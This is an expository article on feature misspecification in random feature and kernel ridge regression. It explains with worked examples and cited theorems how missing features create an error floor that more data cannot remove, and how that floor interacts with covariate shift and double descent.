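# Feature Misspecification in Random Feature Models: How Missing Features Cause Irreducible Bias

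## What is a random feature map, and when are its features misspecified?

A random feature model predicts a number by taking a weighted sum of fixed, randomly drawn functions of the input. Training adjusts only the weights. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) proposed the method as a faster replacement for kernel machines, which were too slow for large datasets. Theorists later adopted it as a simple stand-in for neural networks because they could calculate its error exactly.

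Feature misspecification is a mismatch between the model's features and the features that generate the labels. Most such mismatches only slow learning, but missing features leave an error that no amount of data can remove.

### Linear regression on a fixed feature map

A feature map is a fixed function that turns an input $x$ (a list of $d$ numbers) into a list of $p$ numbers, $\varphi_1(x),\dots,\varphi_p(x)$. A linear model on top of it predicts

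$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,\varphi_j(x).$$

The model is called linear because it is linear in the weights $a_j$, but its features can be nonlinear functions of $x$. With the features $1$ and $x$, the model can fit straight lines, and adding $x^2$ lets it fit parabolas too.

The training data are $n$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$. Each label equals $f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where $f$ is the target (the true function behind the labels) and $\varepsilon_i$ is label noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest average squared gap between predictions and labels. Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights:

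$$\hat a=\arg\min_a\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^p a_j\varphi_j(x_i)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^p a_j^2 .$$

The ridge penalty $\lambda$ pulls the weights toward zero, which makes the fit slightly biased but less sensitive to noise in the labels. If $\Phi$ is the $n\times p$ matrix of feature values on the training inputs, the solution is $\hat a=(\Phi^\top\Phi+n\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y$.

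Once $p$ exceeds $n$, the model can usually match every training label exactly in infinitely many ways. Letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero selects the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyse this "ridgeless" estimator and point out that gradient descent from zero weights converges to the same solution.

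The test error is the average squared difference between prediction and target on a fresh input, $\mathbb{E}_x\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big)^2$. Measuring against new noisy labels instead of $f$ would add $\sigma^2$ to every method's error. Textbooks often reserve "irreducible error" for that $\sigma^2$. Irreducible bias, by contrast, is the test error that remains with fixed features and unlimited data. It would persist even if the labels had no noise, but better features would remove it.

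### Random features and their kernel

The linear model above starts from a list of features, while a kernel method starts from a similarity function $k(x,x')$, called the kernel. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$ is near 1 for inputs close together and near 0 for inputs far apart. Kernel ridge regression predicts at a new point with a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. Finding the weights requires solving a linear system with an $n\times n$ matrix, which takes time that grows as $n^3$. Rahimi and Recht wrote that training on half a million examples could take days on the most powerful workstation.

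Their remedy was to build a short list of features whose products approximate the kernel. Draw $p$ frequencies $\omega_j$ from a suitable probability distribution and $p$ phases $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, and set

$$\varphi_j(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}\,\cos(\omega_j^\top x+b_j).$$

This works because, by a trigonometric identity, the product of the feature's values at $x$ and $x'$ averages over the random phase to $\tfrac1p\cos\big(\omega_j^\top(x-x')\big)$, which depends only on the difference between the inputs. Averaging over the frequencies then gives a Fourier transform of their distribution. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous function of $x-x'$ is a valid kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. So every kernel of this type, once scaled so that $k(x,x)=1$, has a matching distribution of frequencies. The frequencies are normally distributed for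 the Gaussian kernel and Cauchy-distributed for the more sharply peaked Laplacian kernel.

The sum $\sum_j\varphi_j(x)\varphi_j(x')$ is therefore the average of $p$ independent, unbiased estimates of $k(x,x')$. Rahimi and Recht also give a variant that uses a cosine and a sine for each frequency and no phase. For one pair of inputs, the probability that this variant's estimate is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-D\epsilon^2/2}$ with $D$ frequencies. With 1,000 frequencies, the probability of an error of 0.1 or more is below 1.4%.

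Ridge regression on these features takes on the order of $np^2$ operations instead of $n^3$, which is far fewer when $p$ is much smaller than $n$ (Wang, 2026, *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*). On a small regression dataset of 6,500 examples, Rahimi and Recht's Fourier features reached an error of 3.6% in 20 seconds, against 11% in 31 seconds for an exact kernel machine. On a forest cover dataset, however, 5,000 random frequencies left an error of 11.6%, while the exact machine reached 2.2%. A second random map, which sorted inputs into cells of randomly shifted grids, also reached 2.2%. Both maps used the same labels and linear fit, so the difference in error came from the features.

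The model is also a small neural network. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, write it as

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}a_j\,\sigma\big(\theta_j^\top x/\sqrt d\big),$$

where $\sigma$ (no relation to the noise level) is an activation function such as $\max(u,0)$. This is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights $\theta_j$ stay frozen at their random starting values, so that training touches only the second layer. The cosine features are the same thing with a cosine as activation. As $p$ grows, the frozen network approaches kernel ridge regression with a kernel that depends on the activation and on the distribution of the $\theta_j$.

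Every kernel comes with a set of functions. Under mild conditions it splits into a sum

$$k(x,x')=\sum_i\mu_i\,e_i(x)\,e_i(x'),$$

where the $e_i$ are functions that are uncorrelated over the inputs, each with average square 1, and the $\mu_i$ are positive numbers that shrink toward zero. A function $f=\sum_i c_ie_i$ has squared norm $\sum_i c_i^2/\mu_i$. The kernel's function space (in full, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space) consists of the functions for which this sum is finite. Kernel ridge regression is ordinary ridge regression on the features $\sqrt{\mu_i}\,e_i$, so a kernel amounts to an infinite list of features together with a price for each. Using a feature with a small $\mu_i$ is expensive.

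### Teachers, students and the word "misspecified"

Theorists usually study mismatch with a pair of models. The teacher is the function or model that produces the labels, and the student is the model fitted to them. *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, by Sollich, uses the terms this way for Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that makes the same predictions as kernel ridge regression and adds error bars. Sollich studied mismatch because earlier theory assumed that the student was identical to its teacher, which is unlikely in practice. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), the teacher is a trained random feature model, and the student learns from its outputs with no further noise.

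Researchers use "misspecified" for at least four different situations, and a theorem about one can be badly misleading about another. The harmful case, and the only one that causes irreducible bias, is when features are missing. Weighted sums of the fixed features then cannot come arbitrarily close to the target, however large the sample.

### Missing features

Take a single input $x$ with a standard normal distribution and the target

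$$f(x)=x+\tfrac12(x^2-1).$$

Fit a straight line $a+bx$ to it. The line has no feature for curvature. Because $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and because $x^2-1$ has mean 0, variance 2 and no correlation with $x$, the test error of any line works out exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f(x)-a-bx\big)^2=a^2+(b-1)^2+\tfrac12 .$$

More data can bring $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1, but the last term, 0.5, depends on neither. The error is therefore at least 0.5 for any sample size and approaches 0.5 as the sample grows, even if the labels are free of noise. A projection argument proves the same for any fixed feature map. The target's variance is 1.5, of which the line can express 1, so the captured share $\kappa$, the fraction of the target's variance that the model's features can express, is two thirds. Adding $x^2$ as a third feature would raise $\kappa$ to one and lower the minimum error to zero.

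Adding more random features does not help if they are all of the wrong type. A frozen network with the activation $\sigma(u)=u$ produces a weighted sum of straight lines, which is another straight line, whether $p$ is ten or a million. A similar problem arises if we drop the random phases from Rahimi and Recht's cosines and keep only $\cos(\omega_jx)$. These functions and their weighted sums are all symmetric about zero. The model can therefore approximate the curved part of the target very well, but it cannot capture the part equal to $x$, so the floor is now 1 and the captured share is one third.

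Hastie and colleagues study the general linear case, where labels follow $y=x^\top\beta+w^\top\theta+\varepsilon$ but the regression includes only the features $x$, not $w$. For independent features with unit variance, the part of the signal in $w$ stays in the test error. They call this part misspecification bias and describe it as irreducible. The 2021 survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* similarly distinguishes between error due to features unused in learning and error within the class of functions the model can express.

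The older statistical term for a missing feature is omitted variable, which can mislead here because "omitted variable bias" refers to bias in the coefficients. In *Specification Error*, lecture notes for sociology students, Williams (2015) builds a dataset of 500 points from $y=3x_1+2x_2+e$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have standard deviation 4 and $e$ has standard deviation 10, and regresses $y$ on $x_1$ alone. If the two variables have correlation 0.5, the coefficient on $x_1$ comes out as 4 when it should be 3, and a larger sample would not correct it. If they are uncorrelated, the coefficient comes out as 3, and Williams says there is no omitted variable bias.

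Leaving out $x_2$ does not bias the coefficient on $x_1$ when the two are uncorrelated, but it increases prediction error more than when they are correlated. The mean squared residual is about 100 with both variables in the regression, 148 with $x_2$ left out and correlated, and 164 with $x_2$ left out and uncorrelated. A correlated $x_1$ can predict part of the missing variable's effect, while an uncorrelated $x_1$ leaves the whole variance of $2x_2$, which is 64, in the error.

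### A target outside the kernel's function space

If we fit the same curved target with Gaussian-kernel features that include random phases, the model is misspecified by the usual definition in kernel theory, because the target lies outside the kernel's function space. Since $k(x,x)=1$, the absolute value of any function in that space never exceeds the function's norm, but the target grows without limit as $x$ does.

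Yet the test error has no positive lower bound. Functions in the space can follow the parabola closely from $-5$ to $5$ and drop away outside that range, where a standard normal input almost never falls. Following the parabola further reduces the error but requires a function with a larger norm. With more samples, more features and a smaller penalty, the test error goes to zero.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use the word in this sense in *On the Optimality of Misspecified Kernel Ridge Regression*. They proved that for a large family of kernels, those whose function spaces are Sobolev spaces (functions with a given degree of smoothness), kernel ridge regression learns targets outside the kernel's space as fast as any method can. In one experiment the target was an infinite series that grows without bound at the ends of the unit interval, while every function in the kernel's space is bounded.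 The error fell at close to the predicted rate as the sample size grew from 1,000 to 5,000. However, the simulation used only the first 1,000 terms of the series, and that finite sum lies inside the space, with an enormous norm. Only the theorem therefore supports the claim for the full series.

This situation is also common. Zhang and colleagues report that the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard datasets of small images, are very rough relative to the kernel that describes wide, barely trained neural networks.

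Wang proves the corresponding result for random features, provided their number grows fast enough with $n$. The proof assumes that the kernel's functions $e_i$ form a complete basis, meaning that sums of them can approximate every function of finite variance. The phase-free cosines violate this assumption because their $e_i$ are all symmetric, and in that case the mismatch results in missing features.

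A real model has a finite $p$, so its weighted sums cover only a $p$-dimensional set of functions, and most targets lie at least slightly outside it. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) gives an example in which no finite number of random Gaussian features can express the target, although adding one more feature, the constant 1, would make this possible. At any fixed $p$, such a model has missing features and an error floor, but unlike the straight line's, this floor falls as $p$ grows.

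### The right features with the wrong weighting

A model can have every feature it needs and still fit poorly if a feature is scaled so small that it needs a large weight, which ridge regression penalizes. Suppose we add the missing curved feature to the straight-line model, but in the form $(x^2-1)/100$. The model can now express the target exactly, but only with a weight of 50 on that feature, which adds a ridge penalty of $2{,}500\lambda$. If the feature were $x^2-1$ instead, the weight would be one half and the penalty $\lambda/4$. On a small sample with a sizeable $\lambda$, ridge regression will leave the curvature of the scaled-down feature out almost entirely. As the data grow and $\lambda$ shrinks, the fitted model recovers the curvature.

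Sollich's mismatched student and teacher differ in this way. Their kernels share the same functions $e_i$ but have different $\mu_i$, as happens when both are Gaussian kernels and the student's length scale is twice the teacher's. The learning curve can then have long flat stretches and bumps, but the student eventually learns the teacher's function. If one of the student's $\mu_i$ were exactly zero, that feature would be missing, and the student could not learn any part of the teacher's function along $e_i$.

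This mismatch overlaps with the previous one. *Convergence of Gaussian process regression* (2021) uses the term "misspecified kernel ridge regression" both for kernels that are too smooth for the target and for kernels that are too rough. A kernel that is too smooth can put the target outside the function space, while one that is too rough keeps it inside and only penalizes functions by the wrong amounts.

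*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) compares two kinds of misspecified prior in Bayesian linear regression. The error from a wrong prior mean for the weights quickly decays to zero, but the error from a missing feature persists however long the learner trains.

### Extra features

In the last mismatch, the reverse of the first, the model includes features that play no part in the target. *Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features* (2022) and *Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features* (2022) call these fake features. The "misspecified model" in each paper has both fake and missing features, so readers have to check which of the two causes a given effect.

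Fake features cannot create an error floor, because the model can give them zero weight. They do make estimates less precise when data are limited. In another of Williams's examples, adding an irrelevant second variable leaves the coefficient on $x_1$ at 3 but raises its standard error from 0.112 to 0.129. Fake features can also be useful. In *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020), adding many pure-noise features at a well-chosen scale makes the ridgeless fit perform as well as a well-tuned ridge penalty on the real features alone.

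## Why can more data not remove the error left by missing features?

A model with a fixed feature map can only predict weighted sums of its features. One of those sums, the target's projection onto the space of such sums, lies closest to the target. More data help the fit find that sum but cannot bring it any closer to the target, so the distance between them sets a floor on the error.

### Splitting the test error

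Collect the features in a vector $\varphi(x)$, so that a model with weights $a$ predicts $a^\top\varphi(x)$. Its test error $\mathbb{E}\big(f(x)-a^\top\varphi(x)\big)^2$ is quadratic in $a$. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero shows that the best weights $a^*$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_j(x)\,r(x)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } j,\qquad\text{where } r(x)=f(x)-a^{*\top}\varphi(x).$$

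The leftover $r$ is the part of the target that the best weights miss, and its average product with every feature is zero.

Now take any fitted weights $\hat a$ and add and subtract the best approximation:

$$f-\hat a^\top\varphi=r+(a^*-\hat a)^\top\varphi .$$

Square both sides and average over a fresh input. The cross term is $2\sum_j(a^*_j-\hat a_j)\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi_j r]$, which is zero by the condition above, so

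$$\mathbb{E}\big(f-\hat a^\top\varphi\big)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,r^2}_{\text{irreducible bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big((a^*-\hat a)^\top\varphi\big)^2}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

This is Pythagoras' theorem for functions, with the best approximation as the foot of the perpendicular from the target.

More data can reduce only the estimation error, because it is the only term that contains $\hat a$. The least-squares weights $\hat a$ solve the same equations as $a^*$, with averages over the $n$ training points in place of the true averages. With $p$ fixed, those sample averages converge to the true ones as $n$ grows and the label noise averages out, so $\hat a$ tends to $a^*$. The ridge penalty must also shrink to zero, since a fixed $\lambda$ keeps $\hat a$ from converging to $a^*$. The lower bound applies to any procedure that returns a weighted sum of the features, even with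 noise-free labels.

### A formula for the irreducible bias

Suppose the model includes a constant, so that it can match the target's mean and only variances matter. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the other features and $c$ the list of their covariances with the target. The condition on the best weights becomes $\Sigma a^*=c$. The best approximation then has variance $a^{*\top}\Sigma a^*=c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c$, and since the leftover is uncorrelated with it, the two variances add up to the target's:

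$$\text{irreducible bias}=\operatorname{Var}(f)-c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c,\qquad \kappa=\frac{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}{\operatorname{Var}(f)} .$$

For the earlier target $x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)$ and the single feature $x$, this gives $1.5-1=0.5$.

The inverse matrix prevents overlap between features from being counted twice. Suppose we add $x^3$ as a second feature. Its covariance with the target is 3, but its covariance with $x$ is also 3. Solving $\Sigma a^*=c$ gives a weight of 1 on $x$ and 0 on $x^3$, so the bias stays at 0.5. A new feature reduces the bias only if it correlates with the part of the target that the existing features can't fit.

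*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) gives the error of a random feature model at infinite sample size as $\mathbb{E}f^2-V^\top U^{-1}V$. Here $V_i$ is the average product of the target and feature $i$, and $U_{ij}$ is the average product of features $i$ and $j$, both without the means subtracted. Because $U$ and $V$ depend on the frozen first-layer weights, the irreducible bias changes with each random draw of those weights.

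The bias depends on which random features are drawn, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the input have two independent standard normal coordinates, let the target be $x_1$, and give the model one feature $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is a random direction of length 1. If $\theta$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the first axis, the model can capture a share $\cos^2\alpha$ of the target's variance, and the bias is $\sin^2\alpha$. The bias is close to 0 when $\theta$ is nearly parallel to the first axis and close to 1 when it is nearly perpendicular, with an average of one half. In $d$ dimensions, $p$ such features (with $p<d$) capture a share $p/d$ on average, and the share varies less between draws. With 50 features in 100 dimensions, it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Ghorbani and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear random features: under their conditions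 on how $p$ grows with $d$, the bias is close to a fixed value with probability tending to one.

### Correlated features as stand-ins

As Williams's example showed, a missing feature does less damage if the observed ones can predict it. Hastie and colleagues work this out for their model $y=x^\top\beta+w^\top\theta+\varepsilon$ with $w$ unobserved. For any estimate $\hat\beta$ they split the test error at a fresh point $(x_0,w_0)$ into

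$$\mathbb{E}\big(x_0^\top\hat\beta-\mathbb{E}[y_0|x_0]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_0|x_0]-\mathbb{E}[y_0|x_0,w_0]\big)^2 ,$$

where the second term is their misspecification bias. The proof again adds and subtracts one quantity, here $\mathbb{E}[y_0|x_0]$, the best prediction that anyone could make from $x_0$ alone. The cross term vanishes because, at each value of $x_0$, the difference in the second bracket averages to zero.

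If $x$ and $w$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the average of $w$ given $x$ is a linear function of $x$. Let $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_w$ be the covariance matrices of $x$ and $w$, and let $\Sigma_{xw}$ be the matrix of covariances between them. With unlimited data, the fitted weights tend to $\beta+\Sigma_x^{-1}\Sigma_{xw}\theta$ instead of $\beta$. The misspecification bias is $\theta^\top\Sigma_{w|x}\theta$, where $\Sigma_{w|x}=\Sigma_w-\Sigma_{wx}\Sigma_x^{-1}\Sigma_{xw}$ is the covariance of $w$ given $x$.

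Suppose $y=x+w$, where both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, and the model uses only $x$. The missing variable $w$ is $0.6x$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with $x$ and has variance $1-0.36=0.64$. So $y$ is $1.6x$ plus that remainder. As the sample grows, the fitted weight tends to 1.6, leaving an irreducible bias of 0.64. The general formula gives the same value, since $y$ has variance 3.2 and covariance 1.6 with $x$, and $3.2-1.6^2=0.64$. The weight of 1.6 overstates the effect of $x$, which is 1, but it is the best weight for predicting $y$ from $x$ alone. If $w$ were uncorrelated with $x$, the bias would be 1.

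Hastie and colleagues' misspecification bias can be smaller than the irreducible bias in the projection formula, because it is the error left by the best prediction of any form from $x$, while the projection formula uses the best weighted sum. The two are equal in the Gaussian case, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose $x$ is standard normal and $w=(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$, which has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $x$. Since $x$ determines $w$, the misspecification bias of $y=x+w$ is zero, yet the best straight line in $x$ still leaves a mean squared error of 1. Hastie and colleagues' split includes that error in its first term, which therefore does not vanish with more data.

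Adding new functions of $x$ as features can remove the error that comes from using only weighted sums, but removing the rest requires measuring the missing variable $w$. The usual theory of random feature models assumes that the target is a function of the input the model receives, in which case better features could in principle remove all of the bias.

### A different input distribution, a different best approximation

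The weight of 1.6 depends on the correlation between $x$ and $w$. If the correlation vanishes after training, the model's error is $\mathbb{E}(x+w-1.6x)^2=1+0.36=1.36$, while the best weight is now 1, with an error of 1. For a test-time correlation $\rho$, the fitted model's error is $1.36-1.2\rho$, and the smallest error any weight can achieve is $1-\rho^2$.

| Correlation at test time | Error of the fitted weight, 1.6 | Best weight | Error of the best weight |
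|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 (as in training) | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1.36 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| −0.6 | 2.08 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The rule $y=x+w$ and the marginal distribution of $x$ stayed the same, but someone who sees only $x$ and $y$ would conclude that the relationship between them had changed.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a model that is trained on data from West Virginia and predicts employment in Maryland without using education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and the paper's method attributes a substantial part of the model's added loss there to a changed relationship between features and outcome. Collecting the missing education data can cost less than collecting enough new data from Maryland. *When Shift Happens* (2025) notes more generally that a change in one unobserved variable can shift the inputs,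 the outcomes and the relationship between them at once. It also reports that adding an informative proxy for the hidden variable improves predictions in new environments.

A model can rely on a feature that merely correlates with the label even when the feature that determines the label is present. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies data with both kinds of feature. In linear regression, reliance on the correlated feature disappears as the ridge penalty goes to zero, but in random feature models it remains significant. The paper explains the difference by showing that a random feature model behaves like linear regression with a larger penalty.

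The best approximation also depends on the input distribution when the input contains everything relevant and only a function of it is missing. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the example of approximating $x^2$ with a straight line. For inputs spread evenly over $(-1,1)$, the best line is the constant $1/3$. Over $(0,1)$ it is $x-1/6$, and over $(-1,0)$ it is $-x-1/6$. The irreducible bias is $4/45$ on $(-1,1)$, where the line captures none of the variance, and $1/180$ on $(0,1)$, where it captures fifteen sixteenths. A line fitted on $(0,1)$ and then used on $(-1,0)$ has an error of $241/180$, which is 241 times its error on $(0,1)$.

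Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that, among data distributions with the same average label at each input, the best linear weights depend on the input distribution if and only if that average is a nonlinear function of the regressors, which means the linear model is misspecified. If the model can express the target, the best fit matches it at every input, so it does not matter which inputs are common. Otherwise, the best fit has larger errors where inputs are rare to reduce errors where they are frequent. Two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore arrive at different coefficients without either being mistaken. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses this result to define a regression of any type as well specified if its best-fitting parameters are the same for all acceptable input distributions.

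### What happens when the inputs shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes between training and use, while the distribution of labels at each input stays the same. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) notes that, given enough data, a correctly specified model needs no correction for this shift, but that the problem is serious for a misspecified model. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each training point's squared error by the ratio of that input's test density to its training density. The fit then approaches the best approximation under the test distribution, which *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) also uses as its benchmark.

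In the parabola example, reweighting would turn a fit on $(-1,1)$ into the correct line for $(0,1)$ by giving the negative inputs zero weight. It cannot help a model trained on $(0,1)$ and used on $(-1,0)$, because there are no training points in $(-1,0)$ to reweight. It also cannot help with the hidden $w$ in the table, because the distribution of $x$ is the same in training and testing, so every weight equals 1.

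Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, assume that some function in the model class is within $\varepsilon$ of the target at every input, and that no input is more than $C$ times as common in testing as in training. They show that without a correction for this shift, the squared test error of least squares can come arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2$ even with infinite data, although the squared test error of that function is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

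The construction needs only two candidate functions. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=25$, the first is off by 0.1 everywhere, and the second is exact on 96% of the training inputs but off by 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Both have a mean squared training error of 0.01, and a tiny change makes least squares select the second. If the test inputs all come from the 4%, the second function's mean squared test error is 0.25.

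Amortila and colleagues give a method that avoids this amplification without knowing the test inputs. It compares each pair of candidate functions only on training points where their predictions differ by more than a threshold, and it picks the candidate that does best in its worst comparison. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 restricts the comparison to the 4%, where the evenly wrong function has the smaller error. The method's error then stays within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon^2$, however large $C$ is. The proof covers only finite lists of candidate functions, so it does not directly apply to random feature models, whose weights vary continuously. Amortila and colleagues expect that they could relax this assumption.

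*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the average error of kernel regression when training and test inputs come from different distributions. The theory predicts that the fitted function approaches the target as the sample grows, unless the target has components along directions to which the kernel gives zero weight. These directions are the missing features. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the formula with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and check it by simulation. Using 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines, they also found test distributions that gave lower error than the training distribution and others that gave higher error. Wide neural networks trained on the same task followed the predicted curves.

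Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, study random feature regression with Gaussian inputs whose covariance changes after training and a target that is linear in the inputs. They call a shift harder if it moves the test inputs' variance toward directions in which the training inputs varied little. When the training and test inputs have the same overall scale, harder shifts give a higher test error. They also prove that in overparameterised models, adding features never raises the error, bias or variance under shift. This result is about changing the number of features $p$, so it does not apply when $p$ is fixed, where more samples cannot supply the features that the model lacks.

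Shift has a different effect when the model is well specified, as in their warm-up case of ridgeless linear regression with no missing features. The error there is $\sigma^2\,d/(n-d-1)$ times the average ratio of test to training variance across the training data's principal directions. Suppose the training variance is 2 in half the directions and 0.5 in the others, and the variances are swapped at test time. The error is then 2.125 times as large as without the shift, but it still goes to zero as $n$ grows.

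### Why it is not label noise

Buja and colleagues split each label into the best linear approximation, a nonlinearity and noise. The noise is uncorrelated with every function of the inputs. The nonlinearity, which is the leftover $r$ from earlier, is itself a function of the inputs and is guaranteed to be uncorrelated only with the features in the model.

A single dataset usually shows only the sum of the noise and the error from missing features. If every input occurs once, each training point has one residual, and the data don't show how much of it is noise. The shape of the residuals may not help either. Buja and colleagues cite a result by Mammen that, roughly, in models with many features the residuals look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are. Repeated labels at the same input do help if the input contains everything the target depends on, because averaging them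 shrinks the noise but not the error from missing features.

Repeated observations cannot distinguish a hidden variable from noise. If $x$ and $w$ in the worked example are jointly Gaussian, the pairs $(x,y)$ have exactly the same distribution as pairs generated by $y=1.6x$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.64, so no test on those pairs can tell the two cases apart at any sample size. The difference appears only when something else changes, such as which variables are measured or how they are correlated. Measuring $w$ would bring the error to zero in the hidden-variable case and would not reduce it in the noise case. If the correlation between $x$ and $w$ disappeared, the error on new labels would rise to 1.36 in the hidden-variable case and stay at 0.64 in the noise case.

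*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to drop label noise from its equations by adding one more feature to the teacher. The feature's variance shrinks to zero while its weight grows, so that its contribution to the labels keeps the variance $\sigma^2$. The student cannot learn a feature that barely varies, so this part of the target has the same effect in the error formulas as the noise did.

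## How do missing features raise the error when data are limited?

With unlimited data, missing features increase the error by exactly the irreducible bias. With limited data, they increase it further, because every training label contains a part that the model's features cannot represent. Least squares still adjusts the weights to fit that part, as it does with label noise, and these adjustments add error on new inputs.

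### The formula for independent features

Hastie and colleagues calculated the extra error from missing features for the model $y=x^\top\beta+w^\top\theta+\varepsilon$, where $w$ is unobserved. If all the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the signal variance is $S=\|\beta\|^2+\|\theta\|^2$, and $x$ captures a share $\kappa=\|\beta\|^2/S$ of it.

Since $w$ is independent of $x$, each label equals $x^\top\beta$ plus an independent disturbance $\delta=w^\top\theta+\varepsilon$ with variance

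$$V=(1-\kappa)S+\sigma^2 .$$

This $V$ is the effective noise.

Let $X$ be the $n\times p$ matrix of training features and $X^+$ its pseudoinverse, so that the ridgeless fit is $\hat\beta=X^+y$. Because the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the fit's test error is $\|\theta\|^2+\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$. The first term, $\|\theta\|^2=(1-\kappa)S$, is the irreducible bias. The second term, the error in the weights, depends on whether the model has fewer or more features than samples.

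With $p<n$, the fitted weights are $\hat\beta=\beta+X^+\delta$, so their error comes only from the disturbance $\delta$. Their average squared error is $V$ times the average trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. As $n$ and $p$ grow with $p/n\to\gamma$, that trace tends to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

With $p>n$, the training inputs determine the weights along only $n$ directions of a $p$-dimensional space, and the ridgeless fit puts zero weight along all the others. The $n$ directions are random, so on average they contain a fraction $n/p$ of $\|\beta\|^2$, and the fit loses the rest. The disturbance adds an error that tends to $V/(\gamma-1)$. The two errors are perpendicular, so their squares add up. The result, Theorem 4 of Hastie and colleagues, is

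$$
\text{test error}\to
\begin{cases}
(1-\kappa)S+\big((1-\kappa)S+\sigma^2\big)\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex]
(1-\kappa)S+\kappa S\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\big((1-\kappa)S+\sigma^2\big)\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1 .
\end{cases}
$$

The missing part $(1-\kappa)S$ contributes two terms to the error on each side of the threshold. The first is the irreducible bias, which equals $(1-\kappa)S$. The second is the misspecification variance, the extra scatter in the weights caused by the missing features. It equals $(1-\kappa)S$ multiplied by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ below the threshold and by $1/(\gamma-1)$ above it. Label noise adds ordinary variance, which equals $\sigma^2$ multiplied by the same factor. When features outnumber samples, there is also a bias of $\kappa S(1-1/\gamma)$, which affects signal that the model could express and disappears with more data.

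*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the exact average error for any finite $n$ and $p$ when the features are Gaussian. The limiting factors become $p/(n-p-1)$ below the threshold and $n/(p-n-1)$ above it. The average is infinite when $p$ equals $n-1$, $n$ or $n+1$, although any single dataset still gives a finite error.

Take a signal of 5, a captured share of 0.8, label noise of variance 1 and no ridge penalty. The model can express 4 units of the signal and misses 1, and the effective noise is 2. If the model has 100 features, the limiting formula gives these errors as the sample grows:

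| Samples $n$ | $p/n$ | Irreducible bias | Bias from $p>n$ | Misspecification variance | Variance from label noise | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

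The limit is accurate at 200 samples, where the exact formula gives an error of 3.02. Missing features account for about 2 of this, half of which would remain with unlimited data and half of which comes from the finite sample. If the target did not depend on $w$, the error would be 1.

### Why more data can temporarily hurt

In the worked case, the error reaches a local minimum of 4.66 at about 29 samples, then rises without bound as $n$ approaches 100, so increasing the sample from 29 to 89 would make the model much worse. The error drops below 4.66 again only at about 155 samples.

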